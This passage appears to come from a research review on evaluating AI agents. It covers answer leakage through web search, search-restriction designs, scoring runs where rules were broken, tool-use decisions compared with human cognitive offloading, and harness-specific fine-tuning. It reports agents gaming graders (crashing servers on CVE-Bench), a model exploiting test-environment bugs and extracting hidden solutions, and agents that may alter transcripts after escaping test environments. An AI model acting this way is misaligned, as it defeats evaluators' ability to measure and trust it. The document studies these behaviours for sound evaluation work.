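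A high leakage rate can also leave the score almost unchanged. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had apparently already learned most of the answers.

### What each search design keeps and loses

Testers have several ways to limit what an agent can find.

| Design | Keeps | Loses |
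|---|---|---|
| No network | Certainty that the web supplied nothing | Any test of web search, and tasks that need an online service |
| Frozen collection of documents | Searches that others can repeat, with known evidence for each question | Recent pages and most of the web |
| Live web with a date limit | A real search engine and older background knowledge | Useful later pages, while misdated pages still get through |
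| Live web with blocked sites | Most of the web | Everything else on the blocked sites, while copies elsewhere remain |
| Open web with transcript review | The conditions of ordinary use | Repeatability, and any leak the reviewer misses |

Liu and Han replaced a prompt instruction banning web access with a block on the network itself, which is safer because an instruction works only if the model obeys it. They had to leave out eight tasks because grading them requires a public web service. Blocking the network also doesn't remove answers already on the machine. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open, and the history of some SWE-bench repositories contained later changes. Liu and Han's agents could still install software from a local copy of a package store. Testers who allow this must remove later versions of the project under repair, or the agent can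 get the fix the way o3 did.

The BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. When agents search the live web, their scores depend on the model, the harness, the search engine and the date of the test. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed set of 100,195 documents. They gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer the questions. The researchers also added misleading pages from related Google searches.

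With the documents fixed, a tester can change the search engine alone. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares numerical representations of the text. On the live web, a tester could have mistaken a 14-point gap like this for a difference between models. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25, 35.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 93.5% when the researchers gave it the supporting documents, so its main difficulty was finding the evidence.

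Chen and colleagues kept only 830 of the questions. They dropped the rest mostly because o3 found no support, a page could not be copied or the students could not complete the evidence. The remaining questions may be easier to research than the full set. The collection is also an unusual sample of the web because it contains only pages gathered for these questions. To test whether this matters, they added about 9.7 million other pages. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding engine but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They conclude that the smaller collection is adequate, but they tested the larger one with only two weak models. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million documents assembled independently of the benchmark.

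Freezing the documents does not stop a model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. The same study removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus and let six models search the rest. They averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search largely to confirm guesses. The models may also have followed misleading pages that remained in the collection, or declined to answer when they found no support, which many users would prefer to an unsupported guess. This test requires a collection from which testers can delete the evidence.

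*LiveBrowseComp* reduces the role of memorized knowledge by using 335 new questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. This approach works only temporarily, because later models can learn those facts in training.

A date limit is meant to let agents search the live web without seeing pages that appeared after the test. Han and colleagues restricted Perplexity's agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, scores fell but stayed well above those without search. The drop may come from losing leaked answers or from losing useful new pages, and the comparison can't separate the two. The filter also relies on dates supplied with each page, which are sometimes missing. *Temporal Leakage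 in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting questions about past events and found such filters insufficient for a credible test. It recommends stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

The search cutoff date also has to match the task. The fix for a SWE-bench bug is older than the benchmark, so a cutoff at the benchmark's release would leave the fix available. The tester needs to set a separate cutoff for each bug, dated before its fix appeared.

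Blocking particular sites works only if the tester knows where the answers are. Tongyi found an answer on the homework site Chegg, which a ban on Hugging Face would not have blocked. Blocking GitHub would hide many published fixes, but also documentation that programmers normally use. Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not always prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, and had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers, its leakage rate was 78%. A doctor with such a question ought to find the source paper, so finding it counts as leakage only if the score is meant to show how well the agent interprets evidence without the paper's conclusion.

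Letting an agent search the open web and then reviewing its transcript comes closest to ordinary use, but nobody can repeat the test exactly, and the reviewer needs the full record. Commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses. Automatic review also misses some leaked answers. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had identified, with no false alarms. Angulo and colleagues add that a transcript is not reliable evidence once an agent has broken out of its test environment, because the agent may have altered it.

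### How to count a success that broke the rules

A reviewer who finds that an agent looked up an answer must then decide how to score the attempt. Reviewers face the same decision with grader gaming, where the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of finding the answer. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents had to attack a server through a specified flaw. In 4.8% of logs, they succeeded by crashing the server another way, such as by flooding it with random data.

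METR (2026) found that this decision largely determined the result of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. R&D World gives METR's estimates of the model's time horizon under three scoring rules. The table compares them with a rough calculation for Liu and Han's early runs, which assumes that all attempts without the fix would have passed at the same 71% rate as attempts that never used the network.

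| Treatment of attempts that broke the rules | DeepSeek and Qwen with web access, pass rate | GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 21% | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71% | 71 hours |
| Count their successes | About 89% | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for work it did not do, but it also treats a model that could have solved the task honestly as unable to. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with an ability it may not have. Excluding them can bias the result, because the tasks on which the model did not cheat may be easier or shorter than the rest.

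For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out removed the data for several long tasks. These tasks matter most for a long time horizon, because the estimate depends on where the success rate falls to one half. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the estimate above 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

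No scoring rule can recover what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Liu and Han discarded the pass rates from their web-enabled runs and ran the tests again offline. Rerunning the tests takes more work than changing a scoring rule, but it replaces an assumption about the missing attempts with data. The rate of cheating is still worth reporting separately, since prospective users can learn from it how the agent behaves when a shortcut is available.

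### Confidence after a search

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that searching the internet also raised people's estimates of what they know unaided. In *Doom Researching* (2026), Adhikari describes this as people mistaking access to information for their own knowledge. Adhikari expects AI chatbots to strengthen the effect because their fluent explanations resemble the user's own reasoning, but the paper is conceptual and does not test this.

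The nearest evidence about models comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents gave a percentage confidence with each answer. Calibration error measures how far these percentages are from the share of answers that are correct. With BM25, GPT-4.1 was right 14.6% of the time and had a calibration error of 69%. With so few correct answers, an error that large must come mostly from overconfidence. With the better search engine, letting GPT-4.1 also open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed at about 54%. Its confidence therefore seems to have risen along with its accuracy.

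More searching did not reliably reduce calibration error either. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches per question from about 2 to 18, but its calibration error stayed between 40% and 42% with the better search engine. GPT-5's error was 9% with the same engine, so searching does not make every model overconfident.

These results do not show whether models have the bias that Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in people. Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence without search, and their agents rated answers they had just researched rather than their ability to answer alone. If models do have the bias, its cause would have to differ in part from the cause in people, because a search can affect a model's later estimate only through text that the harness keeps.

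A closer test would have a model search for explanations of one set of topics, then estimate how many questions on unrelated topics it could answer with its tools switched off. A control group of runs would make the same estimate without searching first. Both groups would then answer the questions without tools. If searching raised the estimates but not the scores, the model would show a comparable bias. Repeating the test with the search results cleared from the context would show whether the bias depends on their presence.

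## Deciding when to use an external aid

An agent that can search, run code or open its notes has to decide at almost every step whether to do so. A search takes time and money, and its results take up space in the context even when the agent did not need them. People make a similar decision when they choose between remembering an errand and setting a reminder, and psychologists have measured how close these choices come to optimal.

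### The rule and two cases

Let $p_0$ be the chance of success without the aid, $p_1$ the chance with it, $V$ the value of success and $C$ the extra cost of using the aid. The aid is worth using when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > C.$$

Suppose that $V$ is 1, $C$ is 0.05, and the login agent can search the documentation before it edits the code. If searching raises its chance of a correct repair from 0.85 to 0.97, the gain of 0.12 is greater than $C$, so the agent should search, and failing to do so would be underuse. If searching would raise the chance only from 0.95 to 0.97, the gain of 0.02 is less than $C$, so searching would be overuse. The agent should then edit the code without searching, although it will fail slightly more often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for language models.

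The right choice depends on the agent, because a strong model has a higher $p_0$ than a weak one. It also depends on what $C$ includes. For a person, $C$ may be the time to write a note, minus the mental effort the note saves, plus any lasting loss of skill. If $C$ is negative, the aid is worth using even when it does not raise the chance of success.

### How people decide

Kirsh and Maglio's Tetris players often turned a piece on the screen just to see whether it would fit. This saved them about 700 milliseconds per quarter turn compared with turning it in their heads. An observer who counted only the turns needed to place the piece would wrongly call the others wasted. A tester reading an agent's transcript can make the same mistake, since printing a file again may look redundant but be more efficient than working from an incomplete summary.

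A little extra effort can also discourage people from using an aid they need. In 2004 the psychologists Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. Some participants could see the programme details all the time, while others had to move the mouse and click to uncover them. The extra step led people to rely on memory, and they made more errors as a result. By contrast, Evan Risko and Timothy Dunn found that people who could write down a list of letters sometimes did so even when the list was short enough to remember without help.

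To measure how far a person's choice is from the best one, an experimenter has to know how well that person would do with and without the aid. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of experiments that measure both, beginning with one that Gilbert and co-authors published in 2020. Participants drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box. Some circles briefly show a colour when they appear, which means that participants must drag them to the edge of that colour instead when their turn comes. Participants can either remember this or immediately drag the circle next to the correct edge as a reminder. Accuracy is typically 50% to 60% from memory and 90% to 100% with reminders.

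On some trials participants have to use memory, and on others they have to use reminders, which gives the two accuracies. On the remaining trials they choose between 10 points for each correct circle from memory and a smaller number with reminders. If $a_m$ is a person's accuracy from memory and $a_r$ the accuracy with reminders, the two options earn the same when a reminder is worth

$$\frac{10\,a_m}{a_r}$$

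points. For someone with accuracies of 55% and 100%, this is 5.5 points, so that person should use memory when reminders are worth 5 points and set reminders when they are worth 6.

Most people set too many reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reports that a control group of 82 participants averaged 65.1% from memory and 97.0% with reminders. On average, they should have switched to reminders when each circle remembered that way was worth about 6.7 points, but they switched at about 5.1. At 5 points, a reminder earned them roughly 4.9 points per circle, while memory would have earned 6.5.

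Counting reminders is not enough to measure this bias. In a study by Tsai and colleagues, described in the review, older adults set more reminders than younger adults but also remembered less. Compared with the best policy for each person, the younger adults used too many reminders, while the older adults showed no significant bias.

### Confidence, effort and habit

A 2016 review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert proposed that people choose between memory and an aid by judging how well each will work. If so, people with low confidence in their memory should use more reminders even when their memory is good. The results from Ngai and Gilbert's control group fit this account well. Before the main task, participants in that group predicted that they would get 47% right from memory. If that prediction had been correct, they should have switched at about 4.9 points, which is close to where they did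 switch.

Other experiments show that confidence influences the choice to use an aid separately from ability. In one, confidence was unrelated to accuracy but still predicted how many reminders people set. Boldt and Gilbert found the same link in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (2019), even among people who had to think of setting reminders themselves. In the 2020 experiments, easier practice and more positive feedback made people more confident but no more accurate, and they relied less on reminders.

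But one group in those experiments became overconfident and still set too many reminders, which cannot be explained by people doubting their memory too much. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested whether people were also avoiding mental effort. They reasoned that if people only misjudged their memory, paying them for good performance would make no difference, since they would already be choosing what they thought was best. Payment reduced the bias towards reminders but did not remove it, so avoiding effort seems to be part of the explanation.

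Whether avoiding effort is a mistake depends on what the best policy should maximise. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* lists reduced mental demand among the benefits of an aid. By that standard, someone who gives up a point to avoid the strain of remembering may be choosing sensibly, even though they seem to overuse the aid if only points are counted.

Habit is a third influence. Scarampi and Gilbert made participants use either memory or reminders in one phase and let them choose in the next. Many stayed with whatever they had been using.

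Correcting people's confidence does not always improve their decisions about when to use an aid. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (2020), Engeler and Gilbert had participants predict their accuracy on nine practice trials and told them how far off they were. Their self-assessment improved, but their use of reminders did not. Ngai and Gilbert used five practice trials, paid a bonus to the top-scoring half and measured choices more sensitively. The average bias in those choices was 0.8 points with this training and 1.6 without it, and a second experiment with 416 people found the same pattern. Making predictions without feedback did not help. A study by Grinschgl and colleagues, which Ngai and Gilbert discuss, changed people's confidence with false feedback but had no effect on how much they offloaded in a copying task.

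Incentives also have mixed effects. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave the full answer only on request. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no help or only general guidance, and 1 point if they had requested the full answer. This reward had no detectable effect on requests for full answers. Feedback on how much help participants had been requesting, and what this meant for their learning, roughly halved the odds of such requests.

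### Needless and missing tool calls

Zeng and colleagues measured how often models call a Python interpreter on mathematics problems. They first ran each model eight times on each problem without tools, and classed the problem as simple for that model if it answered correctly at least half the time. They then let the model decide whether to use the interpreter. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on harder ones. Yet the interpreter was far more useful on the harder problems, where average accuracy rose from 16% to 46%.

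On the simple problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 86% when the interpreter was available. This drop probably overstates the harm, because problems counted as simple partly when the model had been lucky in the eight runs without tools, so its score would tend to fall in new runs anyway. The call counts do not have this bias. In a further test with 1,024 unaided attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 interpreter calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without the interpreter, and often made no calls on those it solved less than 20% of the time.

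In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) also base the need for a tool on each model's own failures. They ran each of four small models ten times on every question without tools, and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. The models could then use a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. Their decisions about whether to use the tool disagreed with this definition of necessity on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

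These totals do not show whether a model calls more often when it needs to. The counts behind them give the following call rates.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Facts, tool needed | Facts, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

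In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, but usually not by much. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which called the calculator more often on problems it could already solve. The four models did not all err in the same way. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calls, while the two Llama models mostly missed calls they needed.

The definition counts a tool as necessary in some cases where the decision rule would advise against calling it. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and Cheng and colleagues would then count the tool as necessary. If the tool raised the success rate only to 97% and calling it carried a penalty of 0.05, the model would be right not to call it. The definition also leaves out $p_1$, so it counts a search as necessary even when the search would not find the answer.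 Some of the apparent underuse may therefore be correct decisions not to call a tool.

A prompt can change how often a model calls tools, but it does not reliably remove only the needless calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy, medium and hard versions of the same kinds of task, such as arithmetic with small and very large numbers. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Adding "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls at every level, but it lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones. With the same prompt, Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy on hard tasks and gained a little on the rest.

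### What the model's internal state shows

The models' activations contain better information about whether they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations just before it replies, to predict whether the model would fail without the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

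Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect the need for a tool and another to detect the decision to call it. They conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it. Similarly, the review of reminder studies reports that children under nine knew they would forget more with three things to remember than with one, but did not set more reminders.

The comparison with children is imperfect because the children stated their expectations, while a probe only finds a statistical pattern. A probe that detects very long numbers can predict failure at multiplication even if the model forms no estimate of its own ability. The probes of Cheng and colleagues were also weaker on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues about difficulty. Still, the results show that the model often contains the information needed for a better decision, which is useful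 to developers even if the model forms no such estimate.

### Calls whose results go unused

A model can call a tool at the right moment and then ignore the result. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. They compared each model with and without the tool, then secretly replaced every requested crop with one from a random place in the same image. These are the results for three models on V\*, a benchmark of small visual details.

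| Model | No tool | Normal crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Mini-o3 | 82% | 88% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 91% | 30% |

DeepEyes scored 83.3% both with and without the tool, and 83.8% with random crops, so the content of the crops made no overall difference to its answers. The other two models clearly responded to what they saw, but their scores with random crops exaggerate how much they depend on good ones, because they often noticed that a crop was wrong and kept asking for another. Mini-o3 reached the limit on calls in 85% of its runs. When the models had to answer at the limit, their accuracy was still well below normal.

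Wang, Peng and colleagues also sorted the runs by how the model used its crops. They classed 73% of DeepEyes' runs, 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 35% of Mini-o3's as "Calling Without Looking". Qwen3-VL-8B used the tool well in only 21% of its runs, and its whole gain came from those runs. That finding follows partly from the method, which judges a crop by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. Runs in which a crop helped therefore tend to count as good use, while a run in which every crop misled the model counts as not looking. The test with random crops is better evidence because it only compares scores.

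### Forcing, barring and offering the aid

A tester can adapt the reminder experiments to agents by running each task under three conditions. In the barred condition the harness removes the tool, which gives $p_0$. In the forced condition it accepts no final answer until the agent has used the tool, which gives $p_1$. In the optional condition the agent decides, and the tester records the share of runs, $q$, in which it uses the tool. The agent's distance from the best choice on that task is

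$$L = \max(p_0V,\; p_1V - C) - \big[q\,(p_1V - C) + (1-q)\,p_0V\big].$$

Suppose half the tasks are like the first case above, where the aid raises success from 0.85 to 0.97, and half are like the second, where it raises success from 0.95 to 0.97.

| Agent's policy | Loss, first case | Loss, second case | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the aid | 0 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 97% |
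| Never uses it | 0.07 | 0 | 0.035 | 90% |
| Uses it half the time | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 93.5% |
| Uses it only in the first case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |

The agent that always uses the aid has the highest success rate, so a leaderboard based only on success rate would rank it above the agent that chooses perfectly when to use the aid.

Sun, Liu and colleagues came close to this design by comparing five prompts that ranged from requiring tools to forbidding them. But a model may not follow a prompt, so the harness should enforce the conditions that require or forbid tools. The tester should also tell the agent what a call costs, because an agent with no reason to think calls cost anything is following the rule even if it makes a call for a tiny gain.

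Measuring the loss task by task takes many runs. With ten runs in each condition, the measured gain in the first case would have a standard error of about 0.13, slightly more than the gain itself. Grouping similar tasks and estimating the loss for each group is more practical. The tester should use some of the runs to decide which choice is best and the rest to measure its value. Otherwise, a lucky option will look best, and the agent will seem further from the best choice than it is.

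Ngai and Gilbert got more information from each trial by having participants choose a strategy every time, even though on half the trials the computer had fixed the strategy in advance and overruled any choice that differed. A harness could similarly record whether an agent asks for a tool, then grant or refuse access at random. The tester could then check whether the tool helps more on the runs in which the agent asked for it. If it does, the agent is responding to something that varies between runs, such as getting stuck, and the formula underrates the agent.

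If the agent may be ignoring a tool's results, the tester can add a condition in which the harness returns a plausible but irrelevant result. If the score stays the same, the tool's real results did not contribute to it. In a task with dozens of decisions, the tester can save the agent's state just before one of them, then continue from there several times with the agent required to use the tool and several times with the agent forbidden to use it.

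Sometimes the harness can decide instead of the model. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026) had models play the detective game Clue, in which players work out three hidden cards. When the harness gave every player an updated table of the remaining possibilities on each turn, the share of cards they named correctly rose from 24% to 96% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the gains are this large and the table takes little compute, there is not much reason to leave the choice to the model. The experiment never made the table optional, so it does not show whether the models would have asked for it when they needed it.

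### Which human causes have a counterpart in models

People use reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. This reason has the weakest counterpart in models, since none of these experiments shows that they avoid anything comparable. Rewards in training do seem to affect how much models use tools. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and often reward only the correctness of the final answer, with no penalty for extra tool calls. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its average number of rounds of tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

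They then subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a single call raises the expected reward only if $1.95\,p_1 > 2\,p_0$. A call that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.85 to 0.97 easily meets this condition, and one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.97 just misses it. In later tests, the model made 1.7 rounds of calls on average, compared with 5.1 for the version trained without the penalty, and its accuracy was about one point lower. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty causes overuse, at least for mathematics with a Python interpreter. Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest the same cause for unused crops, but only as a hypothesis, because they did not vary the reward.

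Models may have a counterpart to confidence, but the evidence is less direct than it is for people. Experimenters changed people's confidence and saw their choices change with it. In the nearest equivalent for models, Sun, Liu and colleagues inserted an opening sentence, which changed how often models called tools. But that sentence, "I can solve this directly without using a tool", also states the decision, so the model may simply have continued from it. An experimenter could instead insert a statement about the model's past accuracy on similar tasks, without mentioning tools, and see whether the number of calls still changes.

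Tendencies that training leaves in a model's weights are a plausible counterpart to habit. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that six models still tended to call a tool when their internal signals for and against a call were equally strong. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests that needed a tool when none was available. Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases before training on tool use, 41.4% after training without written reasoning and 90.2% after training with it. The paper attributes most of the increase to the reasoning step. However, the version that reasoned had also learned the training task much better, which may have given it a stronger habit of calling tools. Training on mathematics without tools also increased invented calls, which suggests that the cause is broader than practice with tools.

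Scarampi and Gilbert's participants formed their habit during the experiment, but a model with fixed weights can form one during a test only through its context. A tester could force an agent to use search on twenty tasks, bar another copy from using it, and then let both choose whether to search on the same new tasks. If the copies differ only while the earlier tasks remain in the context, clearing the context between tasks would remove the effect. A tendency that persists after the tester clears the context must come from the weights, the standing prompt or a store that the harness did not reset.

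## Performance when the aid is taken away

Barring a tool shows how an agent performs without it. A person who has worked with a tool for months may do worse without it than someone who never had it, so a study of people needs to measure performance with the tool, without it, and without it after a period of use.

The third quantity also needs a control group, because people improve with practice. Suppose students solve 50% of a set of fraction problems. After practising with an AI assistant, they solve 80% with its help and 60% without it. If students who practised alone reach 70%, the assistant has reduced its users' learning by 10 points, even though their unaided score rose.

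In a study by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better than a control group during practice but worse in the exam, and they did not recognise the decline. An assistant that withheld full answers prevented the loss. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, the feedback that reduced requests for full answers also raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about half.

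### Copying patterns and remembering them

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments with 172 students each. Participants dragged pictures of everyday objects into a grid to match a model pattern. They couldn't see the model and their copy at the same time, so they could either look at the model often or remember more of it each time. For some participants the model took two seconds to open, which discouraged looking. After 20 patterns and two short tests of working memory, participants had to rebuild every pattern from memory.

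| Condition | Looks at the model per pattern | Seconds per pattern | Pictures later placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no delay | 3.61 | 49 | 5.9 of 12 |
| Experiment 1, delay | 2.31 | 55 | 7.1 of 12 |
| Experiment 2, no delay, no warning of the memory test | 2.49 | 29 | 4.2 of 8 |
| Experiment 2, no delay, warning | 1.98 | 33 | 5.2 of 8 |
| Experiment 2, delay, no warning | 1.65 | 34 | 5.2 of 8 |
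| Experiment 2, delay, warning | 1.45 | 37 | 6.3 of 8 |
| Experiment 3, free choice, no warning | 3.68 | 43 | 4.7 of 12 |
| Experiment 3, free choice, warning | 3.79 | 45 | 5.2 of 12 |
| Experiment 3, one picture per look, no warning | 12.36 | 35 | 1.8 of 12 |
| Experiment 3, one picture per look, warning | 12.29 | 45 | 4.2 of 12 |

In the first experiment, participants with easy access to the model were faster, even with the delays subtracted, but remembered less. In the second experiment, participants who expected a memory test looked at the model less often and remembered more. Whether or not they expected the test, participants remembered about one picture fewer when access was easy.

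The third experiment is the best evidence of cause, because the researchers forced half the participants to copy one picture at a time. These participants remembered very little unless they were warned. Those who were warned placed about as many pictures correctly as people who could choose how often to look, but were slightly worse at recognising which pictures had appeared. They seem to have memorised the patterns with the attention that copying left free. They also took about ten seconds longer per pattern, which used up the time that constant looking had saved. Unlike in the second experiment, the warning had no detectable effect on people who could choose how often to look.

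These results concern memory for particular patterns. In the first experiment, the two groups did equally well on the working-memory tests that followed the copying task, so there is no sign that an hour of heavier offloading weakened memory in general.

### Saving files and searching the web

Offloading one thing can also help people remember another. Storm and Stone tested this with word lists in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), and an earlier write-up, Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, describes the procedure. Twenty students studied a list of ten words and then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They then studied a second list, counted backwards for 20 seconds and tried to recall it. They remembered 43% of the second list after saving the first and 33% after not saving. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or the saved list was short.

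According to Storm, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, saving helps people remember new information because they stop maintaining what they have saved and concentrate on what comes next. This benefit may depend on the type of test. *Digital amnesia* reports that taking screenshots did not improve later memory in one experiment. It notes that earlier studies found the benefit when people recalled the unsaved material first, whereas the screenshot experiment mixed old and new items in a recognition test.

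Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) made the best-known claim about lost memory, the "Google effect". People remembered a fact less well when they expected a computer to keep it than when they expected the computer to erase it. People who expected to have access later were also better at remembering where to find information. Another of the four experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after such questions, as if the words had distracted them.

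Two attempts to replicate the colour-naming result failed in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) did not settle the matter. These results weaken the claim that people think of computers whenever they face a hard question, but they do not test the claim about saved and erased facts. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Schooler and Storm, listed on UC Santa Cruz's *Benjamin Storm* page, people remember saved information less well only if they perceive the saving process as reliable.

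A later meta-analysis does little to clarify the size of the memory loss. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. But the outcomes included brain activity and people's confidence in their own abilities as well as memory, and the effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, so the average is hard to interpret. Gong and Yang also left out unpublished studies, which may have made the average too high.

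### Where the comparison with models breaks

A person may or may not learn while using an aid, but a model's weights stay fixed during use, so only training can cause a lasting loss. If the login agent searches the web every day for a month, the tester can return it to its original state by clearing its context and restoring its stores, unless the company serving the model has replaced the model. Within a task, or across tasks that share a store, using an aid can change later performance only through the context and the files.

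Some of the human results have rough counterparts in agents working on a single task. An agent that expects to search again may not write down what it found. If the harness then drops the old search results and search stops, the agent has nothing to work from. A tester could copy the warning from the pattern experiments by telling half the agents that search will end at step 20 and checking whether they take more notes than the rest. Saving a file and clearing its text from the context makes room for new material, much as saving a list helped students learn the next one. But the students benefited only when they could rely on the saved copy, while a harness that clears old text frees the same space even if the store fails.

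### Training inside one harness

Many developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on records of an agent working in one harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four such models and their two base models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. Two of the fine-tuned models were trained on records from the OpenHands harness, and the other two on different collections. The figures are percentages of bugs repaired.

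| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a loss that Liu and Han also cite. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these losses, since the base models' scores vary by fewer points.

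Their data also support a milder reading. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points over its base in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so most of the improvement did not carry over, but fine-tuning still helped. The base model Qwen3-32B also lost 21 of its 29 points in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than any of its three fine-tuned versions lost. The researchers took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from published figures instead of measuring them, so differences in test conditions may explain some of each gap.

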